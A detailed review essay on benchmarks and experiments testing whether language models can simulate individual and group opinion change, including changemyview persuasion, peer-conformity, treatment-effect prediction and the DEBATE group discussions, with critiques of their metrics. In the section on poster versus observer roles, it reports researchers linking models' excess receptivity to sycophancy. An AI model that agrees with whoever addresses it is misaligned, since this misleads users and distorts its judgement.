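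The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the intended reply 52.8% of the time. The average was 27.0%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a failure to update beliefs about the user. When a preference had changed and models chose a wrong reply, they chose the outdated one 38.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking among the four wrong replies at random. All 25 models showed this pattern. On average, then, when a preference had changed, models picked the outdated reply roughly 28% of the time and the intended one 26% of the time.

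However, the models were nearly as inaccurate on stable preferences as on changed ones, with average accuracies of 28.9% and 26.0%. Failure to update can explain the three-point difference, but not why the models were wrong about 71% of stable preferences.

How Li and colleagues selected the items probably explains some of those errors. They showed 45,006 candidate items to five models without the conversation history and kept only those that all five got wrong. If the models had guessed independently, about 33% of the items would have passed, but only 9% did. The models could therefore often find the intended reply without knowing the user, and the selection removed those items. On the remaining items, a model that ignores the history tends not to choose the intended reply, so it would probably score well below 20%. When the researchers also kept items that only three or four of the five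 models got wrong, average accuracy rose to 38.9%.

The tendency to choose outdated replies is better established than the reason for the low scores. It persisted under the looser selection rule and when the user had expressed the preference no more than 14 days earlier. With the shorter delay, the gap between stable and changed preferences grew to 5.7 points, and the outdated reply's share of the errors rose to 47.7%, so forgetting over a long conversation can't fully explain the tendency. A memory system that looks up the user's latest statement about a preference wouldn't fix the problem, because in this benchmark the latest statement is the outdated one.

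### Tracking a scripted change of mind

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) focuses on changes in view that users express. Its benchmark has 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products, each with 10 to 50 sessions. Trained annotators wrote 40% of the series and a language model wrote the rest. After each session, the tested model rates the user's current view on several questions, using a scale from −1 to +1, and the researchers compare its ratings with human annotations.

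A script determines what happens to the user's view between sessions. The view can stay the same, change in response to new evidence, or contradict something the user said earlier. In the fourth case, which tests for drift, the user sees no new evidence, but the conversation could lead the model to wrongly infer that the view has changed.

For changes based on evidence, the score compares the model's error with the size of the actual change:

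revision accuracy = average of [1 − (distance from predicted to actual new view) / (distance from old to new view)]

Suppose a user's view of a vaccine moves from −0.6 to 0.2 after reading a study. A model that estimates 0.0 is off by 0.2, while the view moved by 0.8, so it scores 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A model that still estimates −0.6 scores 0. This built-in no-change baseline makes the score easier to interpret than HugAgent's accuracy.

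All seven models beat that baseline. With only the current session, their scores ranged from 0.48 for Llama 3 8B to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Adding the five most relevant earlier sessions raised scores by 0.09 on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.83. These are older models, and their task is easier than HugAgent's, because the user has already reacted and the model only has to read the reaction.

Myakala and colleagues report a trade-off: models that track real changes well also tend to drift. When given the earlier sessions, GPT-4o had the best revision accuracy but a drift score of only 0.61, where higher means more resistant to drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best drift score (0.81) but a revision accuracy of 0.74. Across all seven models, though, the two scores are positively correlated, at about 0.5 with the earlier sessions and 0.7 without them, so the trade-off rests mostly on the contrast between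 GPT-4o and Claude.

More seriously, the drift score penalises accurate tracking, which could by itself create a trade-off. Myakala and colleagues define the score as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point in the same direction. If the user's view hasn't changed, the similarity is 0 and the model gets a perfect score of 1, however much change it wrongly predicts. If the annotators recorded a small shift, a model that detects it exactly scores 0.

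A separate measure avoids this flaw. It takes how often a model's estimate moves noticeably after new evidence and subtracts how often it moves noticeably without any. With the earlier sessions, the difference was 0.63 for Claude and 0.42 for GPT-4o, so Claude was better at distinguishing when there was new evidence from when there was none.

The users in HorizonBench and BeliefShift are fictional, so a high score shows that a model can recover what a writer or a generator decided about a character. Real people may change in ways that neither would write, or keep a preference after an event that ought to have changed it. BeliefShift also scripts the user's messages in advance, so the tested model can't influence anyone. Myakala and colleagues nevertheless present the BeliefShift results as evidence that current models reinforce users' beliefs over time. Testing that would require real users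 and a control group, as in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

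## Do simulated people react to arguments as their human counterparts did?

HugAgent's participants predicted how they would react to imagined situations. In three studies from 2026, participants instead read what others had written and then reported what they thought. The researchers showed models the same text and compared each model's reaction with that of the person it simulated. Most of the models matched individuals poorly, and their stated views often changed too readily. The kind of error depended on what information the models had about the person's starting view and on how the researchers asked the question.

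### Three Reddit comments

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 430 people in the UK for *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* and analysed responses from the 391 who completed the survey on time. This group was representative of the UK population in gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements were that everyone should receive a universal basic income, that penalty shootouts are a good way to decide football matches, and that drugs like Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. About half of the ratings were of a negated version, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income."

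After each rating, the person read three comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. One set had two comments in favour and one against, another had one in favour and two against, and a third was more neutral. The researchers assigned the sets at random. The person then rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This gave 1,173 pairs of stances from before and after reading the comments.

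Each of six models then role-played every participant. The prompt contained the person's demographics, answers to a ten-item Big Five test, familiarity with the topic, and initial stance, followed by the comments the person had read.

| Model | Average difference, person minus model | p-value | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
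| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | <0.001 | 0.90 |

The average difference measures bias. To test whether it differed from zero, Pohl and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of each difference many times and counted how often the resulting average was at least as far from zero as the observed average. Because they tested six models, they required a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Only Llama 3.3 70B had a significant bias.

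The sample is large enough to show that the average bias is small. For GPT-5 Mini, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.08 points. But its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.82 points, the second-largest of the six. The average bias can be small even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if one person moves from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to −1, a model that predicts the reverse has an average bias of zero and an MAE of 2.

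The design makes this kind of cancelling likely. A model that overreacts to whatever it reads would move too far in favour after reading supportive comments and too far against after reading opposing ones. Since about equally many people read each set, its average bias would be close to zero. Pohl and colleagues found that people and models differed within single topics and sets of comments, and that these differences cancelled out in the total.

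The MAE separates the models better, with statistically significant differences in 13 of the 15 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash, the lightweight version in its family, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Within a family, larger models generally did better. In an extra test of the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) had the lowest error in each family, at 0.69 for Gemma 4 and 0.78 for Qwen3.5. Model size had no consistent relation to whether a model's average bias was significant.

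### Frequent small changes

These errors mean little without the no-change baseline for comparison. Its MAE is the average size of people's changes, which Pohl and colleagues show in a chart without giving the number. They report that the standard deviation of those sizes was 0.87, but that isn't enough to work out the average.

Suppose 64% of people kept their rating, 20% moved by one point, 11% by two and 5% by three. The standard deviation is then 0.87, and the baseline's MAE is 0.57, lower than any of the six models' MAEs. If instead 40% kept their rating, 38% moved by one point, 17% by two and 5% by three, the standard deviation is still 0.87, but the baseline's MAE is also 0.87, and every model except Llama beats it. The researchers have released their data, so averaging the sizes of the 1,173 changes would give the baseline's actual MAE. Until someone reports it, even Gemini's MAE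 of 0.64 is not evidence that it predicts changes of mind, because a model could get a low error by mostly repeating the initial stance from the prompt.

On all three topics, people were far more likely than the models to repeat their first rating exactly, while the models often moved by one point. People who did change their rating tended to move further than the models. Overall, the models moved slightly more than people, and the size of their changes varied less. They also chose the neutral option too often and, with few exceptions, the two extreme options too rarely.

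Pohl and colleagues suggest that a model trained to follow instructions may tend to take an option whenever the prompt mentions it. They didn't test this, and hedging could produce the same pattern. Suppose seven of ten people keep their rating and three raise it by two points. A model that can't identify those three might predict the average change of 0.6 for everyone, which rounds to 1. The simulated people would then change their ratings more often than the real people did, and by smaller steps. The model's MAE would be 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the no-change baseline.

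Some of the human changes are also random variation, but we can't tell how much because no group answered twice without reading relevant comments. No model could predict this random variation, so even a perfect simulation of the comments' effect would have an MAE above zero.

The comment rankings give a view of the same process that doesn't depend on the rating scale. For each person and the model playing them, Pohl and colleagues computed Kendall's tau:

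tau = (pairs of comments in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Three comments form three pairs. If the person and the model order two of the pairs the same way and the third differently, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The average tau was close to zero, so a model's ranking was almost no help in predicting the person's.

Participants also disagreed with one another, and some ranked a comment as the most convincing while others ranked it last. Even a model that perfectly predicted the average reader's ranking would therefore get many individuals wrong. The models' rankings varied much less from one simulated person to the next, so they understated how much a comment's appeal depends on the reader.

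### What the persona contributed

Pohl and colleagues then removed parts of the persona for three models but kept the initial stance and topic familiarity. The table shows the average difference between person and model.

| Persona | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| Without demographics | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Without personality | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
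| Without either | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The results show no consistent pattern. Qwen's bias became significant without demographics (p = 0.008) but not when personality was also missing (p = 0.023), and the two figures differ by only 0.01. Pohl and colleagues conclude that these personas don't consistently improve the simulation.

The table only weakly supports that conclusion, because it shows just the average bias. A persona is supposed to help a model tell people apart, and a model could get much better at that without its average bias changing. The MAE for each version of the persona would be a better test.

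A regression on the human data is more convincing. Pohl and colleagues predicted each person's change in stance from the topic, the wording, the initial stance, familiarity, demographics and the five personality traits. Demographics and personality had little effect, so even a model that used them perfectly would predict these changes only slightly better. This fits Coppock's finding that different groups change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount.

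The same regression on the simulated changes found effects that were absent in people. For example, agreeableness predicted the changes of characters played by Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 32B, and ethnicity and education predicted those of GPT-5.2's characters. These effects could reflect stereotypes or chance. Pohl and colleagues list seven of them, using a threshold that about 5% of irrelevant predictors would pass. With about 20 predictors for each of six models, five or six would pass by chance.

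The results did depend on giving the models each person's initial stance. When the researchers withheld it, each model had to infer the stance from the full persona and topic familiarity, then update from that guess. All six models produced a distribution of initial stances that differed significantly from the real one, with too few people at the extremes. Their post-stances also differed significantly from people's on average (p < 0.0001 for every model), even for the five models that had passed the bias test when given the real initial stance.

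The initial stance helps so much because most people end up near where they started. On the accuracy scale that Peng and colleagues used for digital twins, the MAEs in the first table correspond to accuracies of 0.77 to 0.84. Their twins averaged 0.75 when given hundreds of a person's past answers, but not that person's rating of the same statement a few minutes earlier. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

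The collapse also doesn't prove that models update badly from a wrong starting point. If a model puts someone at 0 who is actually at −2, and then correctly predicts a one-point rise, it will predict a final stance of 1 when the real one is −1. Comparing predicted and actual changes, rather than post-stances, would separate errors in the starting stance from errors in the update. A simulation that starts with the wrong opinions still ends with the wrong opinions, and the errors can build up over several rounds.

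### Seeing what others think

Proma and colleagues compared changes in belief directly, but their twins had to generate their own initial stances. The human data come from an earlier experiment in which participants rated their belief in political statements from 0 to 4, then saw a few other participants' ratings and reasons and could revise their own ratings. The new study used data from 341 of these participants, who had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel. Each completed three rounds, giving 1,023 cases.

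The twins were 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each received a person's demographics and Big Five traits, rated the statement, and then saw the same peers as the person had. For 10 of the 12 models, the distribution of initial ratings differed significantly from people's. The highest correlation between twins' and people's initial ratings was 0.31, for Llama 3.3 70B.

The initial ratings also show that the models' own knowledge affects the characters. People gave an average rating of 2.25. Models that don't reason before answering averaged 2.55, and those that do averaged 1.45. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be better at recognising false statements. When a twin rejects a false statement that its human counterpart believed, it gives the model's answer instead of the person's.

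After seeing the peers' ratings, the twins changed their own by more than people did, and the changes correlated only weakly with those of their counterparts. To see whether the twins were conforming, the researchers calculated

social influence = correlation between (peers' average − initial rating) and (updated rating − initial rating)

The correlation is positive if those who start below their peers tend to move up and those who start above them tend to move down. It was about 0.32 for people. Eleven of the twelve models had a higher correlation, eight of them significantly, and Llama 3.2 3B had the highest at 0.55. Only Qwen3 4B had a lower one, at −0.02. Proma and colleagues conclude that models conform more than people.

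However, this correlation measures how consistently someone moves towards her peers, not how far. Someone who always moves a tenth of the way would score 1, while someone who moves all the way half the time and otherwise not at all would score lower.

Random answers raise the score too. Suppose a twin ignores its peers and picks both ratings at random. If its initial rating happens to be high, it is probably above the peers' average, and the next rating will probably be lower, so the twin seems to have moved towards its peers. With three peers whose ratings vary as much as its own, the correlation would be

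1 / √[2 × (1 + 1/3)] = 0.61

That is higher than the score of any of the 12 models. The study's twins were surely less random than this, since the prompt included their initial rating and the reason for it. But Proma and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes answers more varied, and people's ratings may have been steadier. Having the twins rate each statement twice without seeing any peers would show how much of the apparent conformity is noise.

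The twins' initial ratings also differed from those of the people they represented. A twin that starts three points from its peers has more room to move than a person who starts one point away, so the larger changes could come partly from the inaccurate initial ratings. Giving the twins the people's real initial ratings, as Pohl and colleagues did, would have removed this problem.

In a final step, participants chose whom to follow in later rounds. Human participants chose others whose average rating was 0.95 points from their own initial rating. Seven of the nine models that could complete this step chose people whose ratings were further away. Even so, the average rating of the people each simulated participant followed correlated strongly with the average rating of those their human counterpart followed. The models seem to have identified which opinions would attract followers, but they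 gave less weight to how close an opinion was to their character's own.

### Which replies changed a poster's mind

On r/changemyview, users who change their minds after reading a reply give its author a "delta". In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used these deltas as a record of real persuasion. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts. Both replies in a pair answer the same post directly, but only one earned a delta. They excluded deltas given after further discussion, so that each remaining delta could be attributed to a single argument.

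Eight models each took the role of a post's author, with no persona beyond the post's title and text. They read one reply at a time and reported whether it had changed their view. They were not told that half of the replies had persuaded the real author.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

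Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is how often a model and people would agree if each kept their overall share of "yes" answers but gave them at random. The correction matters most when one answer is rare. If only 5% of replies succeed, a model that always answers "no" agrees with people 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0.

In this sample, exactly half of the replies succeeded. Chance agreement is therefore 50% however often a model answers "yes", and the formula reduces to

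kappa = 2 × observed agreement − 1

Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o Mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. This means the weakest model was right about 54% of the time and the strongest about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The models made similar numbers of errors, but of different kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected few successful replies (8.0% of all judgements) but accepted many unsuccessful ones (37.6%), so it marked 80% of the replies as having changed its view. GLM-4.7 made the opposite mistake and marked only 33% that way. Qwen 2.5 32B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.5 also accepted too many replies, whereas GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted too few. MiniMax M2.5's errors were balanced, but it gave the same answer in all three repeated runs for only 58.5% of the replies.

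These results don't include a measure of how well people do at the same task. The model is given only one post by the poster, and another Reddit user with the same information might not do much better than 59%. Some of the labels are also misleading, because a reply counts as a failure even if its author persuaded the poster later in the discussion. But the models' judgments matched each other more closely than they matched the posters', with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55. The models seem to share a standard of persuasiveness that differs from the posters'.

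Chen and colleagues looked for this standard by using features of a reply's text to predict whether it persuaded, separately for people and for the eight models combined. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to persuade, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
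| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |

*Not statistically significant.

Both people and models favoured long replies with links. They differed most clearly on new content. Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used different words from their post, which suggests it raised something they hadn't considered. The models instead favoured replies whose wording was close to the post. Inclusive words such as "we" counted against a reply with the models but made no clear difference to people.

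Formatting has almost the same odds ratio for humans and models, although Chen and colleagues also count it as something that affects only models. The human odds ratio narrowly missed significance, and it is based on 6,032 outcomes, compared with 48,256 judgements for the models.

The researchers' comparison of how posts affect persuasion has a more serious problem. They report that longer posts are harder to overturn, and that this effect is over three times as strong in models as in people. But they sampled replies in pairs, one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post, so exactly half of the sampled replies to each post succeeded, whatever its length. The human data therefore can't show which posts are harder to overturn.

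Another language model, GPT-5.1, labelled each reply as appealing to reason, emotion, credibility or some combination. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of the models on average. This gap is uncertain because there were only about 60 such replies, or 1% of the sample. Replies that combined all three appeals were much more common and did best with both audiences, persuading 57% of posters and 66% of the models. Whether a post was about facts, values or policy made no clear difference to how well the models agreed with people.

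### Answering as the poster or as an observer

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same posts, replies and definition of a changed view. The only change was that the model acted as an outside observer, rather than as the poster, and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

All eight models became more resistant. The share of replies that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled successful fell from 80% to 20%. Its total error rose only from 45.6% to 46.8%, because it now labelled successful replies as unsuccessful instead of the reverse. GLM-4.7, which was already resistant, gave the same answer in both roles 90% of the time.

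Chen and colleagues link the difference to sycophancy. A model playing the poster receives the argument as a message addressed to it and may agree as it would with a user, whereas a model playing an observer has nobody to agree with. They also point out that people tend to show the opposite pattern, expecting a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves.

The observer may also be assuming that persuasion succeeds at a different rate than it did in this sample. Far fewer than half of all replies on the forum earn a delta, so an observer who knows this should usually predict failure. Those predictions would be sensible on Reddit, but they look like resistance in a sample where half the replies succeeded. The receptive models' 80% acceptance rate is too high here and would be much further off in an ordinary thread.

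The observer role also made the effects of most text features more like those seen in people, although it made the effect of reply length less like them. Neither role is clearly more accurate for predicting persuasion, and the choice between them can determine whether a simulated public seems gullible or stubborn.

### Too much movement or too little?

These experiments mostly find that models change their views too readily, and other research suggests the same. Pohl and colleagues cite a study of advice-taking in which ChatGPT shifted its estimates towards advice far more than people did and rarely kept its first estimate. Peng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models exaggerate the effects found in experiments. In HugAgent, by contrast, Li and colleagues describe models as "change-averse".

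| Study | What people reacted to | What the model knew about the starting view | Error the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohl and colleagues | Reddit comments | The person's own rating | Changes too often, by too little |
| Proma and colleagues | Peers' ratings and reasons | Only its own guess | Changes too much, towards peers |
| Chen and colleagues | Replies to their own post | The person's post | Depends on the model and its role |
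| Li and colleagues | An imagined situation | The person's ratings and interview | Misses changes |

Differences between the models explain little of the disagreement between studies. Qwen 2.5 32B is one of Li and colleagues' main examples of a model that fails to change, yet it was too receptive when Chen and colleagues had it play the poster. Llama 3.3 70B was used in HugAgent and in both of the other studies that found too much movement. Pohl and colleagues found the same frequent, small changes in Llama, from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026.

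The kind of evidence is a more plausible explanation. Someone who reads a comment claiming that a basic income would reduce poverty can disbelieve it. Someone told to imagine that rents have fallen by 10–15% has to accept this as fact and say only whether it matters. People should therefore change their answers more often in the imagined case. A model that changes its answers equally often in both cases would do so more often than people after real comments and less often after imagined events. Nobody has yet tested the same people with both kinds of evidence.

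The question's wording could also matter, as the switch between poster and observer shows. Proma and colleagues tell the model "You are the person", the kind of wording that made models more receptive. But wording can't easily explain HugAgent's result. Its published example of a question about a changed view asks how the new condition would affect "your opinion", so the model isn't clearly an observer.

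The biggest difference may be in the measurement. Li and colleagues infer change aversion from low detection scores and high direction scores, but frequent small changes would produce the same combination. Suppose that six of ten people keep their rating and four raise it by two points, while a model raises everyone's by one. The model is right about whether a change occurred in only 40% of cases, but right about the direction in all four cases where the person moved. It isn't averse to change, since it catches every change that occurred and moves by ten points in total, compared with people's eight. On healthcare, Qwen 2.5 32B also scored low on detection (33%) and high on direction (84%).

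HugAgent's results may therefore not conflict with the others. The previous section estimated that the models predicted slightly more changes that didn't happen than changes that did, which fits a model that predicts change too often at least as well as one that predicts it too rarely. The other experiments have better evidence for their claims about which of these errors models make, because Pohl and colleagues compare how often people and models kept the same rating, and Chen and colleagues count missed and false changes separately.

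## How well do models predict opinion change in groups?

Pohl and colleagues' models often misjudged individual readers, but the errors mostly cancelled out in the average. A health agency choosing between two leaflets may only need that average. Researchers have tested how well models predict such averages for hundreds of experiments. Predicting a discussion is harder, because each person also reacts to what others have already said.

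### The average effect of a message

An experiment's average treatment effect is the average answer of the people who saw a message minus the average answer of a control group. Researchers predict it by having a model answer as the members of both groups and then subtracting the averages in the same way.

The best-known test of this first appeared in a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. It covered 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. It covers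 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and describes GPT-4 as about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people.

Because GPT-4 might have read about the results during training, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online by the model's training cutoff, and the correlation remained high. It was lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once, although pooled expert forecasts did only about as well as GPT-4 there. One possible reason for the lower correlation is that the interventions in a megastudy usually share a goal, so a forecaster can't compare 20 ways of encouraging the same behaviour by knowing which subjects tend to produce large effects, though this knowledge does help in comparing 70 different experiments.

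GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. If four messages move opinion by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, but the model's average error is 2.5 points, the same as if it had predicted no effect for any message. The agency could safely use this model to pick the best leaflet, but not to decide whether printing it is worth the money. Halving the predictions would correct this if the factor were known and stayed the same for new subjects.

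Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, used GPT-4 in place of the human participants in 154 experiments from psychology and management journals, all based on written scenarios. GPT-4 replicated 317 of the 417 significant main effects (76%), meaning that it produced a significant effect in the same direction. It replicated 39 of 83 interactions (47%), in which the effect of one factor depends on another. It did worse on sensitive subjects such as ethics and race.

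Of the effects that were not significant in the original studies, 71.6% were significant in GPT-4's simulations, so a significant result in a simulation is poor evidence that an effect exists. GPT-4's 76% replication rate still reflects some knowledge of how people respond, because a model that produced significant effects 71.6% of the time and guessed their direction would replicate only 36% of real effects.

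On average, the simulated effects were 1.43 times as large as the originals. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may amplify weak effects or produce false positives. The simulated participants' answers may also have varied too little. The researchers converted effects to correlations, which are larger when answers within each group vary less, even if the difference between the group averages is the same. If a message moves the average answer by 0.3 points and answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If simulated answers vary half as much, the same shift is 0.4 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues' digital twins varied less than people even with detailed personas, and Cui and colleagues' prompts mostly described a generic participant.

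### Right about the average, wrong about the people

Suppose four people rate a proposal from 1 to 6 before and after reading a message.

| | Before | After | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Eli | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Fay | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Gus | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| *Average* | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| *Standard deviation* | 1.58 | 0.71 | 1.58 |

The model correctly predicts that the average will rise by one point, but it is wrong about every individual. It also fails to predict that the four would agree much more than before. It would be good enough for a company that only needs the average, but it would give someone studying polarisation the wrong answer.

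The opposite can happen too. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested 11 interventions on climate change, such as telling people about the scientific consensus. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated every participant's answers. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and an environmental action, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

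The models' answers were 24 to 26 points away from people's on average. Two standard regression methods trained on human answers did about as well, with errors of 23 to 24 points. But the models' errors on the average effects were around 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions.

A large error in the estimated effect of a message can add little to the error in predicting individual answers. Suppose a model's predictions miss people's answers by random amounts with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the model also places everyone who saw the message 9 points too high, the typical (root-mean-square) error in that group rises only from 30 to √(30² + 9²) = 31.3 points, but the estimated effect of the message is wrong by 9 points.

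Li and Ji also tested choosing a prompt by how well it predicts individuals in the control group, as researchers would have to if they didn't yet know the real effects. The best prompt by this standard, which gave the model examples of answers from similar people, lowered the individual error for all three models but made the effect estimates worse in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error for the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which had the model reason through a psychological theory about values and norms, improved the effect estimates in 8 of the 9 combinations, but researchers looking only at individual errors wouldn't reliably have chosen it.

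Across countries, the correlation between individual error and effect error was 0.10. This is probably too low, because the control group had only about 80 people per country. That leaves the real effects uncertain by several points, which weakens any correlation with them. This noise can't explain why the models did worse than the regressions, though, because both were compared with the same real effects.

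Part of the problem is that the models overestimate the link between people's beliefs and their actions. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 in people, 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's ordinary answers and 0.75 when it reasoned through the theory. When the researchers rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. All three models are small and no longer new, so stronger ones might do better. Still, a simulation that closely matches individual answers may not correctly predict the effect of a message.

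### Four people and three conversations

A discussion has no fixed message whose effect can be measured against a control group. Two papers from 2024, *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* by Chuang and others and *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* by Taubenfeld and others, had models with different personas talk to one another. These groups often agreed too soon or became too moderate, whatever opinions they started with. But to judge whether a group agreed too soon, researchers need to compare it with real people discussing the same subjects.

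Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected such discussions for *DEBATE*. They recruited Americans online and put them in groups of four. Of these groups, 697 (2,788 people) completed the experiment with usable answers. Each group discussed one of 107 statements on which Americans disagree, such as "Angels are real" or "Euthanasia can be justified".

Each participant first privately rated the statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and gave a reason. Over three rounds, they met the other three group members one at a time. In each round, both partners wrote a short, tweet-like public post and then chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone privately rated the statement again. A language model converted the public posts to the same six-point scale, and its labels agreed with human judgement about 90% of the time. Because people met in pairs and in a known order, the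 researchers know exactly what each person had read before every answer.

They then built a digital twin of each participant from demographic facts, the initial rating and reason, and the first public post. They compared twins and people using three errors, calculated separately for public and private opinions:

single-opinion error = average over opinions of |predicted stance − actual stance|

update error = average over people of |predicted change − actual change|

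convergence error = average over groups of |ΔSD in the simulation − ΔSD in the human group|

ΔSD is the standard deviation of a group's stances at the end minus the standard deviation at the start, so it is negative if the members move closer together. If Dana, Eli, Fay and Gus were one of these groups, the model's single-opinion error for their final ratings and its update error would both be 1. The real ΔSD would be 0.71 − 1.58 = −0.87 and the model's would be 0, so its convergence error would be 0.87.

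The first two errors are the same in this example because the model starts from each person's real stance, so any error in the final stance is also an error in the change. The twins in DEBATE also start from real stances, which largely explains why Chuang and colleagues report that models with a low single-opinion error also have a low update error. The convergence error provides more independent information because it depends on how the four members' errors combine.

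### When the simulation reads its own output

DEBATE tests the twins in two ways. In next-message prediction, a twin receives everything its human counterpart has read and written so far and predicts that person's next message. After the last round, it predicts the person's final rating. In full simulation, the twins receive only the starting information and then exchange messages with one another, so from the second round on, every post they receive is simulated.

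The errors were consistently larger in full simulation, partly because the model has less information. If a woman writes in the third round that she still doesn't trust the news, a model that has read her post can easily guess her final rating, whereas a twin in the full simulation has to predict, without that post, that she will keep her view.

Another likely cause is simulation drift, the build-up of error once simulated stances replace real ones. Let e(t) be the error in a twin's stance after round t. If the twin carries a share a of this error into the next round and adds a new error d, then

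e(t+1) = a·e(t) + d

With a = 1 and d = 0.2, a twin that starts with the correct stance is off by 0.6 points after three rounds and by 2 points after ten. With a = 0.8 and the same d, the error is 0.49 points after three rounds and never exceeds 1. A simulation can therefore look reasonable in a short test and still fail over a longer period if the pull back towards the correct stance is weak.

Discussion between twins can reduce errors in opposite directions, but not errors the twins share. Suppose two twins discuss a statement, and each then gives a weight of 0.86 to its own stance and 0.14 to its partner's. If one starts half a point too high and the other half a point too low, both errors shrink to 0.36. If both start half a point too high, the errors stay at 0.5, because each twin is averaging its stance with one that is wrong by the same amount. Twins that run on the same model are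 likely to share biases, such as a preference for moderate answers, and discussion won't remove them.

In one of DEBATE's groups, a participant who certainly disagreed that mainstream news organisations do a good job called them biased and owned by billionaires at the start, and repeated the criticism in the third round. The output of the participant's twin, played by Llama 3.1 8B, described a change of mind, and the twin's final position was certain agreement, at the opposite end of the scale.

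Reminding twins of their starting views seems to limit such changes. When Chuang and colleagues removed the initial rating and first post from GPT-4o mini's memory, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.59 points instead of 0.32, and the spread of public posts fell by 0.57 instead of 0.28. The reminder works similarly to the pull towards the initial opinion in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. In a longer simulation, this effect could disappear if the early statements drop out of the text that the model can see.

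### Too much agreement

Real groups hardly converged, while groups simulated with Llama 3.1 8B converged more. The standard deviation of private opinions fell by an average of 0.10 points in real groups and 0.34 in simulated ones. In public posts, it fell by 0.08 and 0.18, respectively. Much of this over-convergence came from the participants' simulated twins giving up strong opinions, whereas real people were more likely to stay at the ends of the scale.

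The figures for public opinions are uncertain, with standard errors of 0.17 for people and 0.14 for the model. But the same pattern appeared when human readers rated the stances in 20 groups, and when the researchers measured spread as the distance between a group's highest and lowest stance. In 39 of the groups, this distance fell by 0.08 points for people's private opinions and 0.69 for the twins'. Changing the sampling temperature didn't remove the effect.

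The twins also got the direction of the average change wrong. In the same 39 groups, people's private support for the statements fell by 0.36 points, while the twins' support rose by 0.14. Moving too far towards the middle of each group would have left the group averages about the same, so over-convergence isn't the twins' only error.

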